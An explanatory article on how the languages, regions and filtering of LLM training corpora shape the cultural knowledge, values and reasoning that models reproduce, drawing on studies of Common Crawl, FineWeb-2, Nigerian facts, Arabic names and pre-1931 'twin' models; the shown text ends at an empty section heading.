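# How the Cultural Makeup of Training Text Shapes What Language Models Reproduce of Human Reasoning

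## Whose writing does a language model learn from?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from its training text, or corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books, news articles, forum threads and program code. A minority of the world's people wrote most of this material, and a large part of it is in English. The human reasoning, values and emotional expression that a model reproduces therefore depend on who wrote the text and what they left out.

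Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in many passages of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue a given text, such as a recipe or an argument, but it doesn't consistently answer questions. In post-training, developers train it to do so using chosen example answers, people's judgements of which answer is better, or rewards for getting a task right. A chatbot is the product of both stages, so any of its traits may come from either.

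In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues ask which people engineers mean when, as they often do, they compare language models with "humans". Populations differ in how they sort objects, whom they trust and how they describe themselves. Psychologists have mostly studied people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, who tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less loyal to their local groups than most of humanity. A model with "human-like" answers might resemble WEIRD people and few others.

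Countries can be WEIRD to different degrees. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gave every country a value for each letter: a yes or no for Western, mean years of schooling, an index of industrial competitiveness, national income per head, and the political rights score from the research organisation Freedom House. Japan, whose language is one of the best represented on the web, is in the high-WEIRD group even though it isn't Western.

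Which humans a model resembles depends on whose text the corpus contains and on what text leaves out, whoever writes it. People pass on much of what they know through speech and practice, so a perfectly balanced corpus would fix the first problem but not the missing knowledge.

### The languages of the web

The best public source for studying the raw text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the archive away. Google used this archive to build its C4 training set, Meta to build CCNet, and Hugging Face to build FineWeb, so a great many corpora reflect the makeup of the crawl in altered form.

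*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl alongside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. Hindi is not one of the 30. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of text and images in Indian languages, puts Hindi at 0.2% of Common Crawl and ranks it third in the world by speakers. That ranking would place Hindi above Spanish, which has 560 million speakers.

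| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | about 2.7 points |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.45 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.18 |
| Hindi | over 560 | 0.2% | under 0.04 |
| Kinyarwanda (Rwanda) | 13 | 0.003% | 0.02 |

English has about six times as many pages per speaker as Chinese, fifteen times as many as Arabic and more than a hundred times as many as Kinyarwanda. It has roughly 75 times as many as Hindi, but that estimate is less precise than the others because the Hindi figure comes from a different crawl.

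Wealth and long-standing internet access seem to explain more of this pattern than the dominance of English or any other single language does. By the same calculation, Polish gets 5.1 points per 100 million speakers and Czech 11.5, both well ahead of English, whose speaker count includes hundreds of millions of people who learned it at school and may never publish anything in it. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has about twelve times as many pages as Kinyarwanda.

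These shares have practical effects. When Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, although the disadvantage for rare languages is shrinking with each new generation of models. It is harder to explain how a mixture of texts produces tendencies in a model's values or reasoning than how it produces skill in a language.

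Common Crawl counts pages, but W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites and puts English at 49.6% in February 2026. English's share on that measure was 55.6% in 2015, rose to 63.6% in 2022 and then fell. In Common Crawl's 2026 tally of web addresses, African country domains such as Nigeria's and Kenya's account for 0.61% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89% and European ones for 29.70%. Africa's share has more than tripled since 2014, from a very low base. Almost 45% of pages are under .com and .net, which don't indicate a continent and which many African and Asian publishers use, so the tally is only a rough guide to where writers live.

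A corpus that developers have cleaned for training differs somewhat from the raw crawl. FineWeb-2, one of the best-documented cleaned corpora, contains web text in languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, gives the share of documents in each language, including 13.26% in Russian, 12.66% in Mandarin Chinese, 9.36% in German, 8.23% in Japanese, 0.45% in Hindi and 0.31% in Bengali. Polish has 138 million documents, or about three and a half per speaker, while Hindi has under 21 million, with at least 27 speakers for every document.

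The first two languages on that list are those of Russia and China, countries that fit the WEIRD label badly. "The training text is WEIRD" therefore describes the English portion fairly well and the rest only loosely. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) calculate from the published statistics that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2. Africa has over 2,000 languages. Wikipedia, which developers value as clean text, has 341 active editions, and 53 of them are in African languages.

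### From people to pages

Several things have to happen before a person's words can reach a model, and each of them favours some people over others.

To contribute to a model's training text, a person has to be able to write and have an internet connection. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to be online, and to have their output within easy reach of AI companies. They cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world, had no internet access in 2023. That looks too high, since the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that compiles such figures, put the number for 2023 at about 2.6 billion, a third of humanity. Even a correct current figure would understate the effect on a corpus, because a corpus holds decades of accumulated writing. Someone who first went online in 2022 has had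 little time to add to it, and much of what newcomers write goes into messaging apps that crawlers can't access.

People also choose which language to publish in. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.010% of Common Crawl's pages. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine web being mostly in English. The training text therefore includes writing by Filipinos, but mostly in their second language and in the registers they use it for.

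Older writing enters the training data only if it survived and somebody digitized it. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) argue in *From annotation to reasoning* that survival, digitization and canon formation all shape which Danish literary texts are available, and that claims about what a model has learned need to take this into account. Denmark is an easy case because it is a rich country with one main written language. The same three processes presumably remove much more writing where printing came late or the archives are poor.

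A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it can easily miss pages that few others link to. Since October 2024 the foundation has asked volunteers for starting addresses in languages other than English, and Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 people have contributed over 4,700. One good address can lead the crawler to a whole national web, but the effort is still small beside an archive of some 50 billion pages.

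Next, software has to recognise the language of each page. The tool behind Common Crawl's statistics can identify 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A page in any other language gets the wrong label or none, so a developer who selects text by label will lose it or misfile it. Burkert and colleagues warn that languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, probably have more pages than the statistics show. Large models also misidentify languages. Azime and colleagues report that three models from 2024 and 2025 correctly identified the language of a text 63 to 80% of the time for African languages and 94 to 98% of the time for those of western, northern and southern Europe.

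Language identification tools can also mislabel pages in a large language as a small one. *OpenLID-v3* (2026), a paper on telling closely related languages apart, warns that misfiled documents can severely contaminate the data for small languages. English accounts for 41.06% of pages in the crawl and Kinyarwanda for 0.003%. If a tool mislabelled one English page in 10,000 as Kinyarwanda, those pages would make up 0.004% of the crawl and outnumber the real Kinyarwanda pages. Partly to address this problem, Common Crawl and several partners released a test of language identification on web text in 109 languages in 2026.

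### What the filters keep

Developers discard most of the text a crawl collects. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, mention a public pool of training data with more than 240 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large open model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion. With so much text to choose from, the rules for selecting pages can matter as much as the makeup of the web.

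A quality filter is usually a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which gave higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web links, and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores did not correspond to factual reliability or literary prizes, which is evidence against the view that the filter was simply finding better text.

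That experiment compared writing by teenagers in one country, nearly all of it in one language. It did not test how the filter scores a Kenyan news site or an Indian parenting forum, and developers have since adopted other filters. Still, if a filter scores writing from wealthy and poor American suburbs differently, it would be surprising if it did not also score national varieties of English differently, since they differ much more.

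Filtering also works unevenly across languages. For the 20 largest languages in FineWeb-2, *Apertus* kept only the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents, while it sampled the other languages at random. Random sampling avoids imposing an outside standard of quality on the smaller languages, but it also leaves in spam and misfiled pages. A model therefore trains on high-scoring German text and unfiltered Amharic text, for example, and it is hard to call either treatment fair.

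Strict cleaning has its own drawback when a language has little text to begin with. *MADLAD-400*, an open collection that covers 419 languages, comes in a noisy and a filtered version, and its creators acknowledge that the heavier filtering may remove text some users need. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking study for African languages, lists 630 megabytes of Hausa text in the collection for 77 million speakers, and 239 megabytes of Yoruba for 46 million. The Yoruba figure works out at about five characters per speaker, compared with one for Wolof.

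So inclusion in a list of 419 languages can mean very little, and some languages are missing from such lists. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which presents a new Somali corpus, surveys the languages of the Horn of Africa and finds that Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya each appear in three big multilingual collections, while Afar, with about 2 million speakers, is absent from MADLAD-400 and the older CC100. Before the new Somali corpus, none of the four larger languages had its own publicly released corpus with a documented cleaning process.

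Finally, developers remove duplicates, since a model trained on the same page a thousand times tends to memorise it. The cultural effects of this step have had less attention. It mostly removes boilerplate and reposts in languages with plenty of varied web text, but it could remove a large fraction of the available text in a language whose web pages rely heavily on a few much-copied texts, such as scripture or official notices, though the removed copies add little new information.

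### Why language is a poor stand-in for culture

All of these figures group text by language because software can identify a text's language, though imperfectly, but not its culture. Language is an unreliable proxy for culture because people from different cultures can write in the same language, and people from one culture can write in several.

English is a working language of newspapers, courts, universities and social media in India and Nigeria. English pages from these countries count towards the 41%, and no published statistic separates a Lagos newspaper from a London one. English prose also differs from place to place. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a controlled study by Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI's writing suggestions shifted Indian participants' text towards Western styles, which could only happen if the styles differed to begin with. Labelling text by country is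 not much better than labelling it by language, because people take part in overlapping traditions and a country's average describes few of its inhabitants.

Text in a small language does not necessarily reflect the culture of its speakers. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages. These translations, most of them apparently done by machine, made up a large fraction of the web content found in lower-resource languages. The pattern was consistent with bulk translation of low-quality English pages. A model trained on such text could learn to write in Wolof but reproduce ideas from American web pages.

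In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether models get Nigerian facts wrong because they read Nigerian languages badly or because they lack the facts. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate, and translated them into English. The team then asked models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, and checked the answers against official figures. If the problem is reading a language such as Yorùbá, models should do well on Nigerian facts in English, but if they lack the facts, asking in English should not help.

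Asking about Nigeria in English did not help much. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on English questions was 49 to 50% for the two Western countries and 20% for Nigeria, a gap of 30 points. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points, and allowing models to answer the Yorùbá questions in English recovered about 2 of those points. Yorùbá questions about Nigeria had the lowest accuracy of the fifteen combinations of language and country, at 11.2%, even though Yorùbá and Nigeria go together in so much writing. No model got above 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language, not even the strongest commercial ones or the two smaller ones that developers had adapted to Nigerian languages.

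When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best-performing model, tested in English, scored 96% on questions about culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. The original result therefore doesn't show that models know nothing of Africa. The English-language web covers food, customs and presidents far more widely than it does survey tables. An earlier benchmark of everyday African culture had found the opposite ordering, with language a larger obstacle than missing knowledge. The team explain that the results differ because language is the only remaining obstacle where the facts are well covered.

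On LocalBench, a benchmark in the related work they cite, models scored 56.8% on narrative questions about American counties but under 15.5% on numerical ones. Models seem to do about as badly on Nigeria's national statistics as on those of an American county, even though Nigeria has over 200 million people. This also means that part of the deficit comes from a general weakness with numbers in tables and would show up anywhere outside the most discussed places. The 100 Nigerian items also cover fewer independent facts than their number suggests, because 81 of them come from a single survey report. A language model graded the answers, and no human has checked the grading so far.

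Adding more Yorùbá pages to the training text would improve a model's Yorùbá, but it would add knowledge of Nigeria only if the pages contained it. An English-language page from the Nigerian statistics office might add more. Knowing that a dish or custom exists also differs from reasoning like the people whose dish or custom it is, and a model can score 96% on African culture by learning from what outsiders have written about it.

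### What nobody outside the laboratories knows

Common Crawl and FineWeb-2 are stand-ins for the text that leading models learn from, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the makeup of their training corpora by language, country or source. These companies may license newspaper archives, scan books, repeat favoured sources or drop whole regions of the web, and outsiders cannot tell how often they do so. A language's share of pages in a public crawl, for example, could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than its share of the text a given model learned from.

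Atari and colleagues consider WEIRD authorship of the training text the most likely reason for the WEIRD answers they got from OpenAI's GPT, and the public data make that plausible. But they could not inspect the corpus, and the model had also been through post-training, where human judges and written guidelines could also have shaped its answers. Researchers can trace a model's behaviour to its training text with some confidence only where the developers document both the text and the post-training, as Apertus's developers do. Such models are weaker than the leading ones, and far fewer people use them.

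By 2026, leading models learn from images as well as text, and the images usually come from the same web. *Chitrakshara* searched 95 Common Crawl archives covering ten years for pages in Indian languages with usable pictures, because any single crawl held so few. Code makes up a substantial part of many corpora and has its own narrow group of authors. A growing portion of the text has no human author. According to Wilson and colleagues, Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 10 trillion tokens, around 40% of which were generated by other AI models. Synthetic text could in principle fill gaps, if someone asked for Hausa folk tales or Bengali legal arguments, but the model that writes it learned from the old mixture and can draw only on what that mixture contained.

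Of the ways a language model is trained, reinforcement learning least resembles reading. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. When the task is a proof or a working program, an automatic checker decides whether an attempt succeeded, and no author's outlook affects that decision. But people's outlooks have already influenced the base model that makes the attempts and the choice of problems.

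## How does the mix of texts become a tendency in the model?

At every token of pretraining, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus, so the model's predictions come to reflect the makeup of the corpus.

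Suppose the words "my own choice" follow a certain sentence opening 74% of the time in the corpus. A model that gives the phrase a probability of 74% has an average penalty of 0.573. The penalty rises to 0.677 for a model that gives it 90%, because that model is badly wrong in the other 26% of cases, and to 0.693 for one that gives it 50%. The average penalty has two parts. One is the entropy of the continuations, which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies and is zero only when the two match. Training of this kind therefore pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies in its text, whatever they are.

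### A weighted average of writers

When the writers belong to different cultures, those frequencies are a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation and c is a culture. The term p(c | x) is the probability that a text containing x comes from culture c. The term p(y | x, c) is how often writers from that culture, having written x, go on to write y. The sign Σ_c means that the products of these two terms are added over all cultures. The sum, p(y | x), is how often y follows x in the whole corpus, which is also the best prediction a model can make. The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of grouping writers, even if nobody has labeled the texts by culture.

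A prompt might open with "What I studied at university was". If 90% of the relevant texts come from culture A, whose writers continue with "my own choice" 80% of the time, and 10% come from culture B, whose writers do so 20% of the time, the model's probability for the phrase is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The prompt might also include a cue, such as a place name or a form of address, that is 9 times as likely to appear in B's texts as in A's. By Bayes' rule, the cue multiplies the odds that the text comes from B by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1.

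| Prompt | Weight on A | Weight on B | Probability of "my own choice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Cue 9 times likelier in B's texts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cue 81 times likelier in B's texts | 10% | 90% | 26% |

By default, the model follows the majority, but it has also learned how B's writers continue, and a strong enough cue makes it continue as they do. Such a cue can't lower the figure below 20%, because B's writers use the phrase that often.

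For a given prompt, the weights depend on who writes the texts in which that prompt could occur, not on each culture's share of the whole corpus. A question about cricket draws on different writers from a question about baseball, even if both questions are in English.

The method for turning a model's probabilities into text can exaggerate the default. Many systems have a temperature setting that raises each probability to a power and rescales the results. If "my own choice" has a probability of 74% and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.5 raises that probability to 89%, and a temperature of zero makes the model give the majority's answer every time. A model can therefore represent a divided population accurately and still produce only the majority's answer.

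Real models' defaults don't follow the majority this closely. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produced when a prompt named no culture with those they produced when it named one. For time, death and freedom, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. But this didn't hold for every concept and comparison, and the study concludes that the default doesn't consistently favour a single worldview.

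### Tracing answers to documents

To test the account on a real model, researchers have to search the text it was trained on. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, with a similar opening for clothing. A second language model picked out the dishes and garments, and the team used their method, MEMOED, to search the corpus for each one.

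MEMOED counts a document as evidence linking miso soup to Japan if the two names appear near enough to each other for the model to have processed them together, and if the document mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. A document that mentions other cultures somewhat more often than Japan still counts if the two names are within about two sentences of each other. MEMOED then calculates the fraction of all documents mentioning miso soup that count as evidence for Japan, and does the same for every other culture to which the model attributed the dish. If Japan's fraction is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, MEMOED classes the dish as memorised for Japan.

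By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 distinct foods and 26% of the 1,002 garments for at least one culture. But memorised items made up only about 4% of food responses and under 1% of clothing responses on average. Generic items, which the model offered for at least half of all cultures, made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. They included chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Nearly all of the generic garments appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

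The model memorised more items for cultures with more training documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorised dishes made up about 42% of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad, and the model had memorised no garments for 65 of the 110 cultures. It also used items memorised for one culture in answers about another. For example, it described South Koreans wearing kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its memorised items appeared in answers about other cultures, with a correlation of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

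Naming a culture is about as strong a cue as a prompt can contain, so the formula implies that the answers should come almost entirely from text about that culture. This is partly true for Mexican food. For poorly documented cultures, the model seems to have had too little text to learn the pattern, and it answers with what people eat and wear in general. A model can reproduce a minority pattern only if it had enough text to learn it from, and many cultures have far less than the 10% of texts that the worked example gave culture B.

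Li and colleagues regard the generic items as undesirable, though they grant that these aren't necessarily wrong. For clothing, the generic items may well be the better answers, because a Japanese neighbour is much more likely to be wearing a shirt than a kimono. Some of the correlation between documents and memorised items probably comes from the method itself, which uses document counts to decide what the model has memorised. The study also covers only one family of models and shows only correlations, since nobody retrained OLMo with more text about Trinidad to test for a causal effect.

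### When frequent words cause the trouble

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models handle Arab names worse in Arabic than in English, even though Arabic writers mention Arab people and places far more often. This suggests that the amount of text is not all that matters. The paper's benchmark, CAMeL-2, contains 58,086 names of people, places, dishes, drinks, sports clubs and religious sites from Arab and Western cultures, and 367 passages in which such names can occur, all in both Arabic and English.

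In one test, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had to find the name in a passage. In Arabic, it found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. When the same passages were in English, it found 99% and nearly 100%. For women's names, the gap was 14 points in Arabic and disappeared in English. Even in Arabic, though, the model did slightly better on Arab authors and drinks than on Western ones. In a second test, models compared possible fillings for a blank in sentences where only an Arab name or dish made sense. In nearly all cases, they preferred the Western filling less often in English than in Arabic, although they had difficulty with food and drink in both languages.

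Naous and Xu then counted how often each name occurs in mC4, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training corpora. Accuracy was low for some kinds of names that appeared fewer than ten times. It was highest for names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times, and it fell for those that appeared more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

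Very common Arab names often double as ordinary Arabic words. Makloube, the name of a dish, also means "flipped", and one place name is also the word for "proposed". Even the models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, while most models came close to 90% on those without one. Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have another meaning, so part of what looks like a model's bias towards the West can be difficulty with ambiguous words. Other languages in Arabic script add to the difficulty. The Moroccan town name Ouazzane, for example, matches a Farsi word for "weight".

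Tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens, makes this worse. The usual methods merge frequent strings into single tokens, so the town's name and the everyday word enter the model as the same unit. Models did worst on Arab place names that formed one token. The problem was most visible in ARBERT, which has a very large Arabic vocabulary, even though it was trained only on Arabic.

One can read this as the mixture formula applied to the meanings of a word. If a string is usually the adjective, the model reads it that way by default unless the surrounding sentence contains a strong enough cue to override that reading. More Arabic text of the same kind might not help much, since it would add uses of the string as an adjective as well as a town name. But CAMeL-2 measures whether models recognise names and which names they prefer, so it doesn't show whether ambiguity has a comparable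 effect on values or styles of reasoning.

### Why the language of the prompt is a weaker cue than it should be

According to the formula, the language of a prompt should be a very strong cue. Few people outside Indonesia write in Indonesian, so a question in Indonesian should put nearly all the weight on Indonesian writers, apart from any that goes to machine-translated pages. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of what models assume when a question names no country, uses the legal drinking age as an example. A model may have learned Indonesia's drinking age, but that knowledge doesn't help someone who asks in Indonesian and gets the American answer.

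*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts that name a culture with prompts that only imply it through their language, and calls the difference in the models' answers the explicit–implicit localization gap. The researchers found that models have local knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers without an explicit cue. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal numbers also brought this knowledge out. They report preliminary evidence that a single adjustment works across cultures, moving each answer towards the culture of the prompt's language.

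Studies differ on where inside a model the local answer gets lost. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and found that the knowledge was present but suppressed at the last step, where the model converts its internal state into words. CultureScope, an earlier study of everyday customs, found that the internal representations of less documented cultures were entangled with those of dominant ones. The two studies used different questions and measurements, and both faults could exist in the same model. The distinction matters in practice because a better prompt might get around suppression at the output but would do less to fix entangled representations.

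### Does a model work through English?

A model uses the same internal numbers for every language. This helps with languages that have less training text, because the model can apply in Hindi what it learned from English pages. It could also let English-language writers influence Hindi answers, which, according to the formula, wouldn't happen in a perfectly trained model.

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, the hidden state, into another. The logit lens reads a hidden state partway up the stack as if it were the final one, to find out which word it would produce. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, and found that the middle layers favoured English words before the later layers switched to the target language. When the model translates a French word into Chinese, for example,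 the middle layers might favour the English word. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites this and similar studies as evidence of an internal "English-thinking".

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) is more cautious. It applied several techniques to the same hidden states in up to 12 models. One was the logit lens, and another compared each hidden state with clusters of states typical of each language, without converting it to words. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave far more weight to English than the cluster comparison did, and the cluster comparison mostly pointed to the language of the question. The two kinds of measurement agreed poorly throughout the training of the two models whose intermediate versions are public. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so there is no independent way to decide which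 technique is right.

The makeup of the corpus seems to matter. When translating between non-English languages, Llama 2 gave English words a relatively high probability, Aya-23 a lower one, and the more multilingual Apertus a lower one still. When the cluster method assigned one of Apertus's hidden states to the wrong language, that language was almost never English. Bayazit and colleagues expected post-training to pull models towards English, because its examples are often less multilingual than the pretraining text, but they found little systematic shift. All these models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they differ in much more than their corpora.

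In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) removed that last problem by training their own models. They trained small networks on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the proportion of English from 90% to 20%, and trained one more on the other four languages alone. They then broke each network's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that respond to particular content, and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. In the 12-layer networks, the first and last layers were specific to a language and the middle layers were shared, whatever the mixture. The network trained without English had the same structure.

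A model can therefore use a shared middle stage without translating into English. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared stage a property of the architecture, which is a strong conclusion to draw from networks of about 178 million parameters and a single mixture without English. They also accept that models trained mostly on English may lean towards it. They measured how far the languages share features, but concepts shared by all five languages could still be shaped more by one than by the others.

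They also traced part of the weakness in Arabic to tokenization. Even with a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, Arabic words often broke into small fragments, and the model's first layers used their capacity to reassemble them. Naous and Xu had also found problems with Arabic names that stayed whole, so changing token length alone won't solve the problem.

The influence of English is easier to establish in what models write. *I play of the cello* (2026), which tests whether models carry English constructions into other languages, cites earlier findings that models overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax in other languages and sometimes prefer English word order where word order is free. Some internal evidence from newer systems also suggests an English influence. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how models internally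 form answers to mathematical problems in 11 languages and found that the process was consistent across languages and broadly aligned with English. But a model can form an answer to an equation in the same way in every language without reproducing American views on marriage, and these experiments do not test whether English-like representations lead to Western values.

### Changing only the corpus

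The most direct test of the mixture account is to train two models on different text and keep everything else the same. This is hard to do for cultures, because few have enough digitized writing to train a capable model. Historical periods are a useful substitute, because people in the past had different values and knowledge, and libraries have scanned a great deal of their writing.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained models on Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then measured their surprise on entries from historical annals compiled later. Surprise is the logarithmic penalty used in training, taken here relative to a modern model. For the largest model, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising as events up to 1820, while general-purpose modern models showed no such difference. Liu also trained smaller models with and without a set of later court records. Adding the records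 lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to diverge at the 1820s, where the added records start.

The same project shows how easily a corpus can differ from its description. By a common rule of thumb, Liu's first version effectively ended in 1644, but it contained material from the twentieth century. Other teams have built date-limited models in English and in Polish, including *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which draws on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913. They found that it and similar models assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, whereas the probabilities from Llama 3.1 stay comparatively flat. Almost 98% of their corpus is a collection of books digitized from Harvard's library, so the model resembles the people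 whose books Harvard acquired more than the population of 1913.

The largest comparison involves talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text from FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computing. The twin's accompanying page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, lists the same number of training tokens. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy. A model can apparently develop some basic skills from almost any large body of English, but its knowledge depends much more on the particular texts used.

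*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well both twins represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a kind of author and a date, and the model must assign a higher probability to what such an author wrote than to plausible wrong answers. One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The right answer comes from a 1922 history by an Indian nationalist, who stressed that Indians had introduced Western education before Macaulay, and a wrong one comes from an 1882 colonial government report.

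| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing under constraints | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (text before 1931) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Modern twin (web text) | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Changing the corpus roughly doubled the scores on the first two tasks. Qwen, a general-purpose model more than five times as large, did worse than either twin on both. When Underwood and colleagues let models write their answers freely, however, the historical models did worse than commercial ones, though none of the models was fully persuasive. A strong modern model can produce a fair imitation of the past when asked, even though historical text is a small part of its training data.

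Comparing the twins shows that the corpus caused their differences, but not which of its properties did. Software transcribes old text from scanned pages, and Levine and colleagues found that training on such transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, or about 70% after simple cleaning. Books, patents and court cases also differ from web pages in subject and style, whatever their date. The old corpus also contains some later text, so talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War.

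The evidence is thinner for moral judgement. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict whether a model would call contested situations good, bad or neither. Half of the design used talkie and half used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants who interacted with talkie became less inclined to think that the past was more moral than the present. This finding is about the participants, and the two models differ in size and post-training as well as in the age of their training text. Yakura and colleagues warn that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date, and that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

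Historical models are particularly hard to post-train, because someone has to teach them to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after that stage, a habit it is very unlikely to have learned from the prose of 1930.

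## Whose values does a model express when no culture is named?

The weighted average in the previous section predicts that a model's default answers will lean towards the people who wrote most of its text. Researchers usually test this by giving the model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, most often the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and beliefs with national samples of adults. For its seventh wave, from mid-2017 to early 2022, interviewers questioned most respondents face to face.

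One question is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. A researcher gives a model the question and the permitted answers in a prompt that names no country. Because the model normally draws each answer at random from its probabilities, the researcher runs the prompt many times and averages the answers. Doing this for every question produces a profile, which is a list of averages in the same form as the list for Japan or Mexico.

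The two lists can then be correlated:

s_n = correlation over all questions q of m_q and h_nq

Here m_q is the model's average answer to question q, and h_nq is the average answer in nation n. The score s_n is close to 1 when the model gives high answers to the same questions as people in that nation. Adding the same amount to all of the model's answers does not change s_n. A researcher can compute s_n for each nation and check whether it rises or falls with another variable, such as national wealth.

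Other studies plot the model on a map alongside countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) converts the model's answers to ten questions into two coordinates, using weights calculated from human survey data. A prompt that names no country still has to describe the respondent somehow, so the study averages over synonyms such as "average person", "typical human being" and "world citizen". "World citizen" is hardly neutral, since people who call themselves that presumably have opinions in common.

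### GPT among 65 nations

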